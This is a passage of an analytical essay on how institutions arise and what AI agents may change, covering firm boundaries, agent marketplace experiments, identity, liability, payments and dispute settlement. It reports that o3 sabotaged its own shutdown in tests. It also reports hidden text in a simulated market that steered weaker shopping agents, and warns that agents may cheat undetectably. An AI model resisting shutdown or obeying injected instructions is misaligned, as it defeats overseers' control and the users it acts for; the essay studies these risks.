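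In 1810, the year Parliament came within one vote of lifting the British restriction, a British underwriter warned that letting in more companies would end individual underwriting, and pointed to America as proof. Parliament lifted the restriction in 1824, new companies rushed in, many failed, and Lloyd's survived. This supports Kingston's explanation, although premiums had collapsed after the wars, which would have made it hard for any new company to succeed. *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance* (Pearson and Doe, 2015) describes a further form, small mutual associations of shipowners in London and the provincial ports. The underwriter's forecast was wrong even though he had a recent example from the same industry, a much closer comparison than most that people now make with AI.

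### Does a crash come first?

Carlota Perez, on whom Weyl and colleagues rely, divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions and proposes that each follows the same sequence (*Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, 2012). Financiers first fund the new technology for two or three decades while governments stand back. After a bubble bursts and a recession follows, governments build institutions that spread the benefits in a "golden age" of similar length. She dates the beginnings to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, and the crashes to 1793, 1848, 1890, 1929 and 2007. The intervals from beginning to crash are 22, 19, 15, 21 and 36 years.

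The table allows a rough test of Perez's account. Of the eleven institutions in it that appeared after 1771, six began during the early phase, before she expects rebuilding to happen. These include two government institutions, company registration (1844) and the railway commission (1887), but lawmakers strengthened both after the next crash, in 1855 and 1906. A weaker version of her sequence may therefore hold, in which governments start an institution during the boom and strengthen it after the crash, though two cases are thin support. Her first revolution does not fit even this version, because English company law hardly changed for a generation after the canal panic of 1793.

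Perez also says that the length of the recession depends on how well governments respond, which makes the theory hard to refute. In 2012 she thought the economy was ready to move into a golden age. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she still places that age in the future and observes that the computing revolution has lasted much longer than earlier ones.

In the same article she argues that AI belongs to the computing revolution, much as plastics belonged to the age of mass production. Any forecast based on past waits therefore depends on when the wait began. An institution with the median wait should have arrived in 1996 if the wait began in 1971, but would arrive in about 2050 if it began with the AI agents of the mid-2020s.

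### Do new economic actors wait a generation for rules?

The blog post *When Will AI Agents Get Their Wagner Act?* claims that new kinds of economic actor operate in a "governance vacuum" for a generation or more, and gives three American examples. The American Federation of Labor was founded in 1886, and the Wagner Act protected collective bargaining in 1935. Industrial corporations operated for about half a century before the securities law of 1934. The Federal Reserve was created in 1913 and gained independence from the Treasury in 1951.

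These waits depend heavily on which law one counts. Congress passed its first antitrust act in 1890, 44 years before the securities law. A statute created the Federal Reserve, so it had rules from its first day, and its 38 years are the time it took to revise them. Unions also faced existing rules, but hostile ones. In the Pullman strike of 1894, the government sent troops and imprisoned the union's leader.

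Some new actors got suitable rules quickly. The Dutch East India Company and Britain's early railway companies received them with their charters. Wyoming gave decentralised autonomous organisations a legal form in 2021, five years after the first prominent one appeared. The median delay in the table is about a generation, so "a generation or more" describes the slower half of the institutions.

### Have the waits become shorter?

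Technologies themselves now spread much faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer ones arriving sooner. Fink and colleagues extended this to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for spinning machinery, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. They estimated that the lag falls by about 1.1 percent with each later year of invention, halving roughly every 62 years. Solar power and electric cars are large exceptions, with lags of 56 and 37 years.

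Part of this decline may come from the data, since Fink and colleagues' figures end in 2023. By then, a technology from 2009, such as fourth-generation mobile networks, could not show a 50-year lag. The figures leave out countries that had not yet adopted it, just as the table leaves out failed institutions. Countries can also adopt a technology early without using it heavily. Developing economies use these technologies about 53 percent as intensively as rich ones, though mobile networks are an exception.

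Institutions show a weaker trend. The eight nineteenth-century cases in the table had a median wait of 41 years, and the three from the computer age had a median of 22. But the three recent institutions are all private, and the nineteenth-century median for private institutions was 29 years. With so few cases, a drop from 29 to 22 could easily be chance, and the oldest case in the table took only 17 years. Government rules for new technology still seem slow, since the European Union's protections for online sellers came 25 years after eBay opened.

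### Crises as triggers

Only two of the twelve institutions, the Dutch company's permanent capital and the American depository, came out of an acute crisis. Most of the others arose from everyday inconveniences, such as travellers having to buy a second ticket or clerks having to decode Telex messages. Crises mattered more where someone had been blocking a change. The panic of 1825 led to the end of the six-partner limit on English banks within a year, and American brokers accepted federal investor insurance once their own fund was nearly empty.

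Kingston and Caballero review a theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that helps explain this. In the theory, people without political power can threaten rulers only during rare crises. Once the threat fades, rulers have no reason to keep promises of later reform, so reformers have to secure the change while the crisis lasts. In terms of the formation condition, a crisis briefly makes it easier to overcome the losers.

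But many crises changed little. After Charles II stopped paying his bankers in 1672, the Bank of England did not open for another 22 years, although merchants already wanted a public bank and could have copied Amsterdam's. The panic of 1793 left the six-partner limit in place. A fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers in 1911, and the Wagner Act came 24 years later. Crises are also common. If one strikes about every ten years, every new institution will arrive within ten years of one, whether or not the crisis caused it. A better test would list the crises first and count how many led to an institution within, say, five years.

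Crises also give little guidance about what form an institution will take. The wars that began in 1793 sped up the growth of both Lloyd's and the American insurance corporations. A forecaster who foresaw the wars could have predicted a boom in marine insurance in Britain and the United States, but would have needed to know about the Bubble Act and Lloyd's origins in a London coffee house to predict who would supply it.

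## Which existing firms and intermediaries could AI agents displace?

AI agents could displace middlemen much faster than anyone could build a new institution, because customers can stop paying a broker without waiting for a law or a members' vote. The middlemen most at risk are those who mainly search, compare and pass on offers. Whether agents will make firms smaller is less certain. Cheaper coordination lets a company buy more from outsiders but also manage more work itself, and economists disagree about which effect will be larger.

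### The Coasean singularity

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. These costs are largely the time people spend arranging deals, and agents may soon do that work for the price of some computing. If transaction costs fall far enough, a company that kept a task in-house because dealing with outsiders was too much trouble can buy it from them instead. The "singularity" would be the point where these costs are so low that Coase's reason for having firms, which is to avoid them, mostly disappears. The paper predicts "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy, but doesn't predict that firms will vanish.

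Agents can also negotiate more patiently than people. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027, and conduct many similar negotiations at once. Some of the resulting deals would never have happened otherwise, so they displace nobody.

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already hire a human agent or rely on a platform to find a match.

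| Feature of the market | Examples | Who helps people now | What an AI agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Homes, jobs, investments | Estate agents, headhunters, financial advisers | Read all the documents |
| Very many possible partners | Dating, freelance work, rentals | Tinder, Upwork, Airbnb | Assess thousands of options instead of a sample |
| Options that take effort to judge | Start-up funding, university admissions, business purchasing | Consultants, matching services | Compare every option on every attribute |
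| One side knows more | Used cars, insurance, legal services | Brokers, comparison sites | Check many sources against each other |
| One side has more practice | Home buying, weddings, estate planning | Professionals who do it every day | Draw on experience from millions of deals |

Everything in the last column is information work, the kind of work in which computers displaced travel agents and floor traders. An insurance broker who compares policies is therefore more exposed to displacement than the insurer that pays the claims.

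AI agents may replace intermediaries more easily on one side of a market than on the other. Someone selling a home mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, including the commute, the schools and the style of the house. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread more easily where preferences are simple. The seller's estate agent therefore looks easier to replace than the buyer's, but in the United States estate agents also run the databases where sellers need to list their homes.

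AI agents may also have a price advantage. A human agent who charges 2.5 percent on a $400,000 home earns $10,000 whether the sale takes a week or six months. Software is almost free to copy, so its suppliers should find it harder to charge that much. But if an AI agent negotiates better when it uses more computing, its price could still rise with the value of the deal.

### Congestion, hidden prices and platforms

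When AI agents make searching easier, they can create more work for the people who receive the inquiries. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 50 employers have one vacancy each. If each person has time for 10 applications, an employer gets 20 on average and needs 100 minutes to read them at five minutes each. If everyone's agent applies for every job, each employer gets 100 applications and needs more than eight hours. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and note that employers already receive many AI-written applications. They expect some platforms to respond by charging for posts or limiting them. Headhunters who know which applicants are serious might also become more useful.

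Their other main counterweight is price obfuscation. Sellers who face better-informed buyers can make their prices harder to compare, for example with a low headline price and many extras. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it mostly did not. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers who find exactly what they like are less willing to switch to a cheaper product.

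Whether platforms lose their position depends partly on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the customer brings along from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which customers borrow from the platform as they would borrow shoes at a bowling alley. A customer's own agent could compare Walmart with Amazon, or skip both and deal directly with the manufacturer. A platform's agent has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. Platforms can also block outside agents, and some already try to through lawsuits and terms of service. So the intermediary that survives may be the one that controls access, much as estate agents did with listings. (One of the chapter's authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though he writes in a personal capacity.)

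### The firm's choice in numbers

Suppose a company needs its manuals translated. An outside supplier would charge 100, and finding the supplier, agreeing terms and checking the result would cost another 20. Doing the work in-house would cost 110.

| | Cost of buying | Cost of making | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 + 20 = 120 | 110 | Make |
| Agents cut transaction costs to 5 | 100 + 5 = 105 | 110 | Buy |
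| Agents also cut the cost of making to 98 | 105 | 98 | Make |
| The supplier uses agents too and charges 90 | 90 + 5 = 95 | 98 | Buy |

The company buys whenever *p* + *t* < *m*, where *p* is the supplier's price, *t* the transaction cost and *m* the full cost of making. A forecaster who knows only that *t* will fall from 20 to 5 cannot predict whether the company will buy, because a fall in *m* of more than 5 would cancel the effect. The 1987 forecast that computers would move work into markets held production costs fixed and changed only coordination costs. AI agents do the translating as well as the negotiating, so they change both sides of the comparison.

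Klein and Wieczorek's *The Headless Firm* (2026) makes the most detailed case that companies will buy work from outside instead of doing it in-house. If every supplier connects once to a shared technical standard, they don't need separate connections to one another. Britain's railways got the same benefit from their clearing house. Klein and Wieczorek expect companies to shrink to a thin layer that takes requests and passes them to small specialist agents, especially in fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

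They say this holds only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers working on it. If each extra supplier adds new ways for the parts to conflict, the cost of checking cancels out the savings. They also concede that AI makes monitoring and reporting cheaper inside companies, which on its own would favour larger ones. Both founded a company that sells infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the forecast, but they do say which measurements would refute it. If the forecast is right, for example, adding a supplier should cost about the same in a large system as in a small one.

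Responsibility may also keep work in-house. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that agents make markets cheaper to use, but points out that a company must still evaluate, defend and stand behind what it bought. If a translated manual tells customers to connect the wrong wire, they will blame the company whose name is on the cover. The company might therefore buy the translation but keep its own reviewers.

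### Why firms might grow

Human limits explain much of why one big firm does not make everything. People can explain only part of what they know, and only slowly. Many would rather not work, so somebody has to supervise them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh argue that several of these limits may not apply to AI, because agents can pass information to one another almost instantly and their designers can in principle build them without any wish to shirk.

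Hadfield and Koh describe two ways agents could favour large firms. The first is scale. Agents produce data as they work that can be used to improve them, and a firm can copy the improvement to all its agents at once, whereas an experienced worker has to train colleagues one by one. The firm with the most work would improve its agents fastest, and its costs would keep falling. The second is scope. If an agent's skill in one industry carries over to another, and if managing unrelated businesses becomes cheap, a firm can expand into many industries.

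A 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, which the chapter summarises, suggests that the second change could be abrupt. Firms in the model can merge, combining their capabilities, or split, dividing them. As the cost of holding different capabilities in one firm falls, and different markets come to value similar capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the model is right, several years of stable firm sizes would be weak evidence that AI has no effect on them. The switch would not necessarily harm consumers, since a firm can be large without having much power over prices.

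The argument depends on agents doing what the firm wants. In the same chapter, Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what goals their systems pursue, and that agents might cheat in ways people cannot detect. A firm with a million agents may need less supervision to prevent laziness but much more to guard against hidden cheating.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar forecast from Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. They apply this to ownership. A café's manager should own the café if only she can know the neighbourhood's tastes, because ownership gives her more reason to learn them. But if software can extract the same knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own the café and coordinate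 it with all the others.

Their model also limits how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. Suppose a chain has *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information from *K* of them. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and *α* the share of the uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

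*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés, *α* at 0.1 and headquarters able to follow 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the return by more than 5.5. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100 without changing the benefit of coordination, a factor just above 1.1 is enough.

Like Klein and Wieczorek, they count connections and observe that a central hub replaces the many links between managers with one link per manager. The same count therefore supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether the hub is a public standard that anyone can join or a headquarters that owns the assets.

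Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retailing before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. This decline fits the theory, but cheap imports, motorways and private equity could have produced much of it without any change in who knows what. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions local, including competition law, professional licences that require a human to decide, and rare situations on which AI has little data. They expect these to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though small firms may still do well during a turbulent transition.

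### Experiments with agents that trade

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) built a simulated market to test how well agents shop. Each of 100 simulated customers had an agent that shopped among 300 simulated businesses, which had agents of their own. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer might want a particular dish and live music, and the customer's agent had to find businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

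The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. For a meal that costs $20 on average, an agent that paid $18 scored $22 if the restaurant met every requirement, and minus $18 if it lacked the live music the customer had asked for.

When the researchers handed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gains for customers. The leading models did worse when agents had to search for themselves, though they still beat picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for the music. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65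 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also rarely compared offers. Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its food.

They also let some businesses cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rivals, or hidden text instructing the customer's agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, but some weaker models sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden commands. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be much harder to sway with advertising than people are, and this result supports that expectation only for the better models.

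Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from long lists comes partly from the design of their experiment. All the models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers properly. The gap between perfect and ordinary search is probably the more lasting finding. An agent that can talk to any business still needs an intermediary to tell it which ones to talk to.

Used cars, insurance and legal services pose a further difficulty because the seller knows more than the buyer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested AI agents in such a market, which economists had earlier tested with people. Some seller agents traded at a loss when they could have declined, and some buyer agents kept approaching sellers when they would have earned more by staying out. Agents that make these mistakes are poor replacements for brokers.

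Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents trading real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then an agent traded for each person on the office messaging system for a week. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Of the participants, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

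Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two of the copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. People with Opus each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one copy, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

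People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06 and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. If customers cannot tell a good agent from a bad one, competition may not drive out the bad ones.

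The trial shows that agents can already search and haggle, at least for small items. It did not test whether agents can replace the protections that eBay and similar sites provide, because the traders were volunteers from one company who would see each other at work.

### Early market figures

Software is the best place to look for a shift between making and buying, because AI agents are good at writing it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) collects figures that point in both directions. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, 32 percent said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build its own version. This shift brings work into firms, the opposite of what a simple reading of the Coasean singularity predicts. But in the American national accounts, the share of software investment that firms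 build for themselves fell from 14.0 percent in 2022 to 13.3 percent in 2025, while the share of packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent.

The survey and the national accounts could both be right. The survey counts anyone who skipped one purchase, however small. The national accounts value software that firms make for themselves by what they pay their developers, so they miss the change if the same developers build twice as much. The accounts also end in 2025. A first version is also the cheaper part of building a tool, because the company then has to test, host and repair it. Malo and colleagues describe an open-source project that used agents to build 12 rivals to programs such as Photoshop and Excel in 12 days. In the project's own plans, the programs' median readiness for real work is 50 percent.

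The freelance marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork have both lost customers. Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9 percent in a year and its marketplace revenue by 15.5 percent, according to its latest quarterly report. Its managers partly blamed AI for the losses in the kinds of work that are easiest to automate. Upwork lost 4.1 percent of its clients but increased its operating profits. Shahidi and colleagues suggested that agents could improve the matching of clients with freelancers, but some clients may have stopped needing a freelancer.

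The steepest fall was at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. People posted 112,934 questions a month there in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen 37 percent between 2017 and 2022, but it fell much faster after that, and an earlier study found that activity dropped further after ChatGPT's release than on comparable forums. The site still exists, so counting surviving organisations would again miss the displacement.

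None of these figures measures firm size or covers the estate agents and insurance brokers in the table above. Software publishers employed 652,900 people in the United States in August 2026, close to their 2022 peak of 664,300, although one might expect them to suffer first if customers built their own tools.

### Institutions that keep their form

Displacement usually means that another arrangement takes over an institution's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss that could happen even if the institution keeps its name and does its work better than before. Governments, companies and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff, all of whom can object, refuse or leave. If AI does the work,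 the institution no longer has to keep them content.

A state that taxes the profits of AI companies depends less on taxing its citizens' wages, so it has less reason to listen to them. Elections, courts and shareholder meetings might all continue even as people lose influence over them. Losing power in one area would also make it harder to defend in others, since workers who have lost their bargaining power have less money and influence to defend their votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many separate decisions to use the cheaper and better system would be enough to cause it, without hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

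Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a milder version of the worry. Concentrated firms can lobby more effectively, and people who expect AI to make the decisions may invest less in education, which tends to accompany political participation. They think the outcome depends on both governance and technology.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) replies to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It observes that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence, and it criticises the mechanisms they propose. The assumption does need defending, because a slow loss gives people time to notice and organise, as American farmers did against the railways, and their resistance could slow the technology itself. But the farmers had leverage, since politicians needed their votes and the railways wanted to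 carry their crops. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would be losing this leverage while they needed it.

Laws could keep people in their jobs by requiring a human judge, pilot or doctor, and many people would probably want that anyway. How much human influence this protects depends on whether the human ever changes the result. A loan officer who approves every recommendation from an AI system satisfies the rule but has no influence on who gets a loan. Researchers could measure this influence by how often human reviewers overrule the system and whether they are right to.

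People could also protect themselves by owning shares in companies that AI runs, but this safeguard is limited because governments can override shareholders' rights. In 1612, the Dutch government cancelled the promise to return the capital of the Dutch East India Company's shareholders. Economic history has no close precedent for institutions that can do without other people, because even the most closed ones, such as the Venetian Great Council after 1323, still needed others to row the galleys and pay taxes.

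## What institutions would AI agents need, and which are being built?

AI agents that trade with strangers would need much of what people need: a way to show whom they act for, someone responsible for their mistakes, a means of payment and a way to settle disputes. Existing institutions provide these, but they were designed for people and companies. By late 2026, several companies had built ways for agents to identify themselves and pay, though agents were still buying little. Systems for liability, licensing and dispute settlement were mostly still proposals or early versions.

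### Identity and registration

States had to build legal identity. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh write that China's Qin rulers imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that they could tax and conscript people. Today companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Hadfield and Koh find nothing comparable for AI agents, so a supplier that contracts with one may not know whom to pursue if the agent does not pay.

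Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay now cover part of this by letting a shop check that an agent is genuine and that a cardholder has authorised it. They work only at the checkout, and neither is a public register.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a more general system in which each agent has an identifier that its owner controls without a central registry. The identifier would link to a public file with the keys for checking the agent's signature, and organisations could issue signed credentials to the agent. For example, a marketplace might certify that an agent has completed 500 sales. A buyer's agent elsewhere could check the marketplace's signature and rely on the certificate if it trusts that marketplace.

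One person could still create a million identifiers. When a scheme gives something to each person, Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for proof that a unique person is behind the agent. The Worldcoin project scans people's irises for this purpose, so everyone has to trust whoever runs the scanners.

### What counts as one agent?

Anyone who keeps a register of AI agents has to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example set in 2030. A user asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT, and sends small, cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because it has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which program decided to use that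 network.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with consistent goals. They think the law will need both, because the people who build and use agents often cannot foresee or watch everything the agents do. Similarly, if a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop, because the worker was best placed to prevent the attack.

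A penalty deters a wrongdoer only if it sets back the wrongdoer's goals. Suppose Anna always takes the blame when her twin Betty steals. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop her. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent might resemble the twins in either case. Agents can also be hard to penalize because an owner can replace an agent's underlying model while keeping its name, and some agents exist only for one task.

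There is a little evidence on how models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The models that resisted shutdown resisted more often when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies, though the models may simply have responded to a dramatic prompt.

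There may be no single right way to count AI agents. *The Pando Problem* compares AIs to Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens that people can count as one tree or as thousands, depending on the purpose. The law could similarly count owners for collecting damages and models for investigating why many agents failed at once. Thick identity has a harder problem because it assumes that agents have fairly stable goals, and Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether today's language models do.

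### Who answers for an agent?

One way to make AI agents accountable, which Hadfield and Koh describe, is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that is liable for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and it usually holds employers liable only for acts within a worker's actual or apparent authority. If an agent is told to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which acts fall outside its authority. This approach would probably require new liability rules.

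The other way is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with corporations, so that people could sue it in its own name. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. The "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose combines the two approaches, because a publicly identified human owns a company that AIs run.

Each A-corp would have a unique number and a digital master key. The AI managing the A-corp would hold the key and issue limited permissions to other AIs. For example, it might let one copy look at network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission and would not need to know how many agents there are. If one of these AIs misused its permission, the A-corp could not defend itself by saying that a subordinate had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat the A-corp as the only actor.

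Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and A-corps would hold both. An AI that gave broad permissions to others with different goals would risk losing these resources, and badly run A-corps would go broke. The survivors would behave like single agents that respond to fines. This argument assumes that competition weeds out bad arrangements, an assumption North came to reject for human institutions. An A-corp could also do a lot of damage before going broke.

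Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners. If an owner puts £50,000 into an A-corp that causes £400,000 of damage, the victims would get at most £50,000 unless the owner was personally at fault. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody, though they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. But that owner could have chosen not to use the agent, and would have thought harder about using it if liable for the full £400,000. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime.

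Other lawyers think AI agents' actions can have legal consequences without the agents becoming legal persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, observes that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so an AI has no legal duties to obey. He would give agents duties without personhood. The law firm Jones Walker summarises a similar proposal by Gervais and Nay, who would attribute an AI's conduct to the people or firms that developed, deployed or used it. Attribution is harder when agents from several companies share a job. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now under discussion assume a single agent, although developers already build systems in which one agent passes parts of a request to agents from other companies.

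At least one government has shown interest in going further than the A-corp. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in June 2026, with limited liability and no need for human shareholders. Such a corporation would remove the human owner that Arbel and colleagues rely on for thin identity.

### Payment

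Cards already work well for buying flights and groceries, and agents can use them too. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes such purchases from the tiny payments that programs make to one another for data or computing power. A seller that pays a fixed 30-cent fee on each card payment would lose 28 cents on a 2-cent sale.

The engineers who built the web reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", for payments in 1997, but it went almost unused. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare revived it in a payment protocol called x402. An agent asks a server for data, the server replies with code 402 and a price, and the agent pays in stablecoins and asks again. The payments firm Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched a rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026.

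| To 21 April 2026 | x402 | Machine Payments Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | 11 months | About 5 weeks |
| Payments | 109.6 million | About 115,000 |
| Total value | $15.0 million | About $25,000 |
| Average payment | 14 cents | 22 cents |

The totals exclude transactions that Artemis identified as tests or as people paying themselves. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but the averages in the table, which come from Visa's own totals, are much higher. Perhaps most payments are tiny and a few large ones raise the average. The total of $15 million in 11 months is very small compared with the trillions of dollars Visa's cards handle each year.

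Agents do not use cards much either. In April 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay was live for American cardholders and Visa's version was in trials (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). But in September, Visa's chief executive said that people were using AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). On its October earnings call, Visa called payments between businesses promising, while AI-driven commerce as a whole remained low (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026).

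Payment systems are probably not the main obstacle, because people may reasonably hesitate to let agents spend their money while models still often fail at shopping. In November 2026, Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television for someone who has not said exactly what they want. To pass, a model had to ask enough questions to justify its choice, and to buy nothing if nothing was suitable. The models passed 57.2 percent of runs overall, and the best model passed 82.2 percent.

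Cards and stablecoins are also becoming less distinct. Several start-ups that began with stablecoins alone have added cards and bank payments, and some card-based systems are adding stablecoins. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* presents the company's agent products as extensions of the security it built for online and mobile shopping. In 2024, it would have been right to predict that agents would need a way to pay, but only partly right to predict an entirely new payment network.

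### Disputes

Visa acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a chain of payments between AI agents. Someone who buys a faulty kettle by card has a set time to dispute the payment, and there is one order to examine. An AI agent may make thousands of payments an hour, many of them to agents that pay others in turn. Suppose a travel agent's software pays 10 cents for hotel data, and the supplier buys part of it from a third agent for 4 cents. If that part is wrong and the traveller loses a £300 booking, refunding the 4 cents does not help much.

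Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* reports that by March 2026 more than twenty protocols let agents find services, negotiate or pay, and that none dealt with what happens when a transaction goes wrong. The report was published by the backers of a new dispute standard, and it understates the dispute handling that exists, since card payments by agents still pass through networks with their own dispute rules. Stablecoins have no equivalent, so the gap does exist there.

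The American Arbitration Association, a century-old non-profit that settles commercial disputes privately, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 with the software firm Integra Ledger. Websites can use the protocol to publish terms that agents can find, including the governing law and where disputes will be settled, and to keep proof that the other side agreed. Anyone with a web server can adopt it, and it doesn't require a blockchain. The founding contributors include Google, IBM, the stablecoin company Circle and the retailer Wayfair, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

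The announcement gives no usage figures for the protocol, but it cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle over $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028, a million times what x402 had carried by April 2026. The two figures measure different things, but the forecast leaves little time for usage to grow. The Association also stands to gain, because agreed terms that send disputes to arbitration would bring it cases. As with the London and Birmingham Railway and its clearing house, this interest makes the founder more likely to bear the cost.

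Recording the terms of an agreement settles only part of a dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* says a framework must establish who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. The Legal Context Protocol mainly covers the agreement and relies on other systems for the rest.

The American Arbitration Association also has an AI arbitrator. Didia's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) reports that by February 2026 it was in use for two-party construction disputes that rest on documents alone, with human arbitrators validating its decisions. That may suit a disagreement over a builder's invoice, but nobody will pay a human to review a 14-cent payment. A draft standard for automated settlement, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), was submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards,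 and was due to expire in April 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its existence is weak evidence of demand. The Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (2026) suggests that if the industry builds nothing, courts may write the rules case by case.

### Records, insurance and licences

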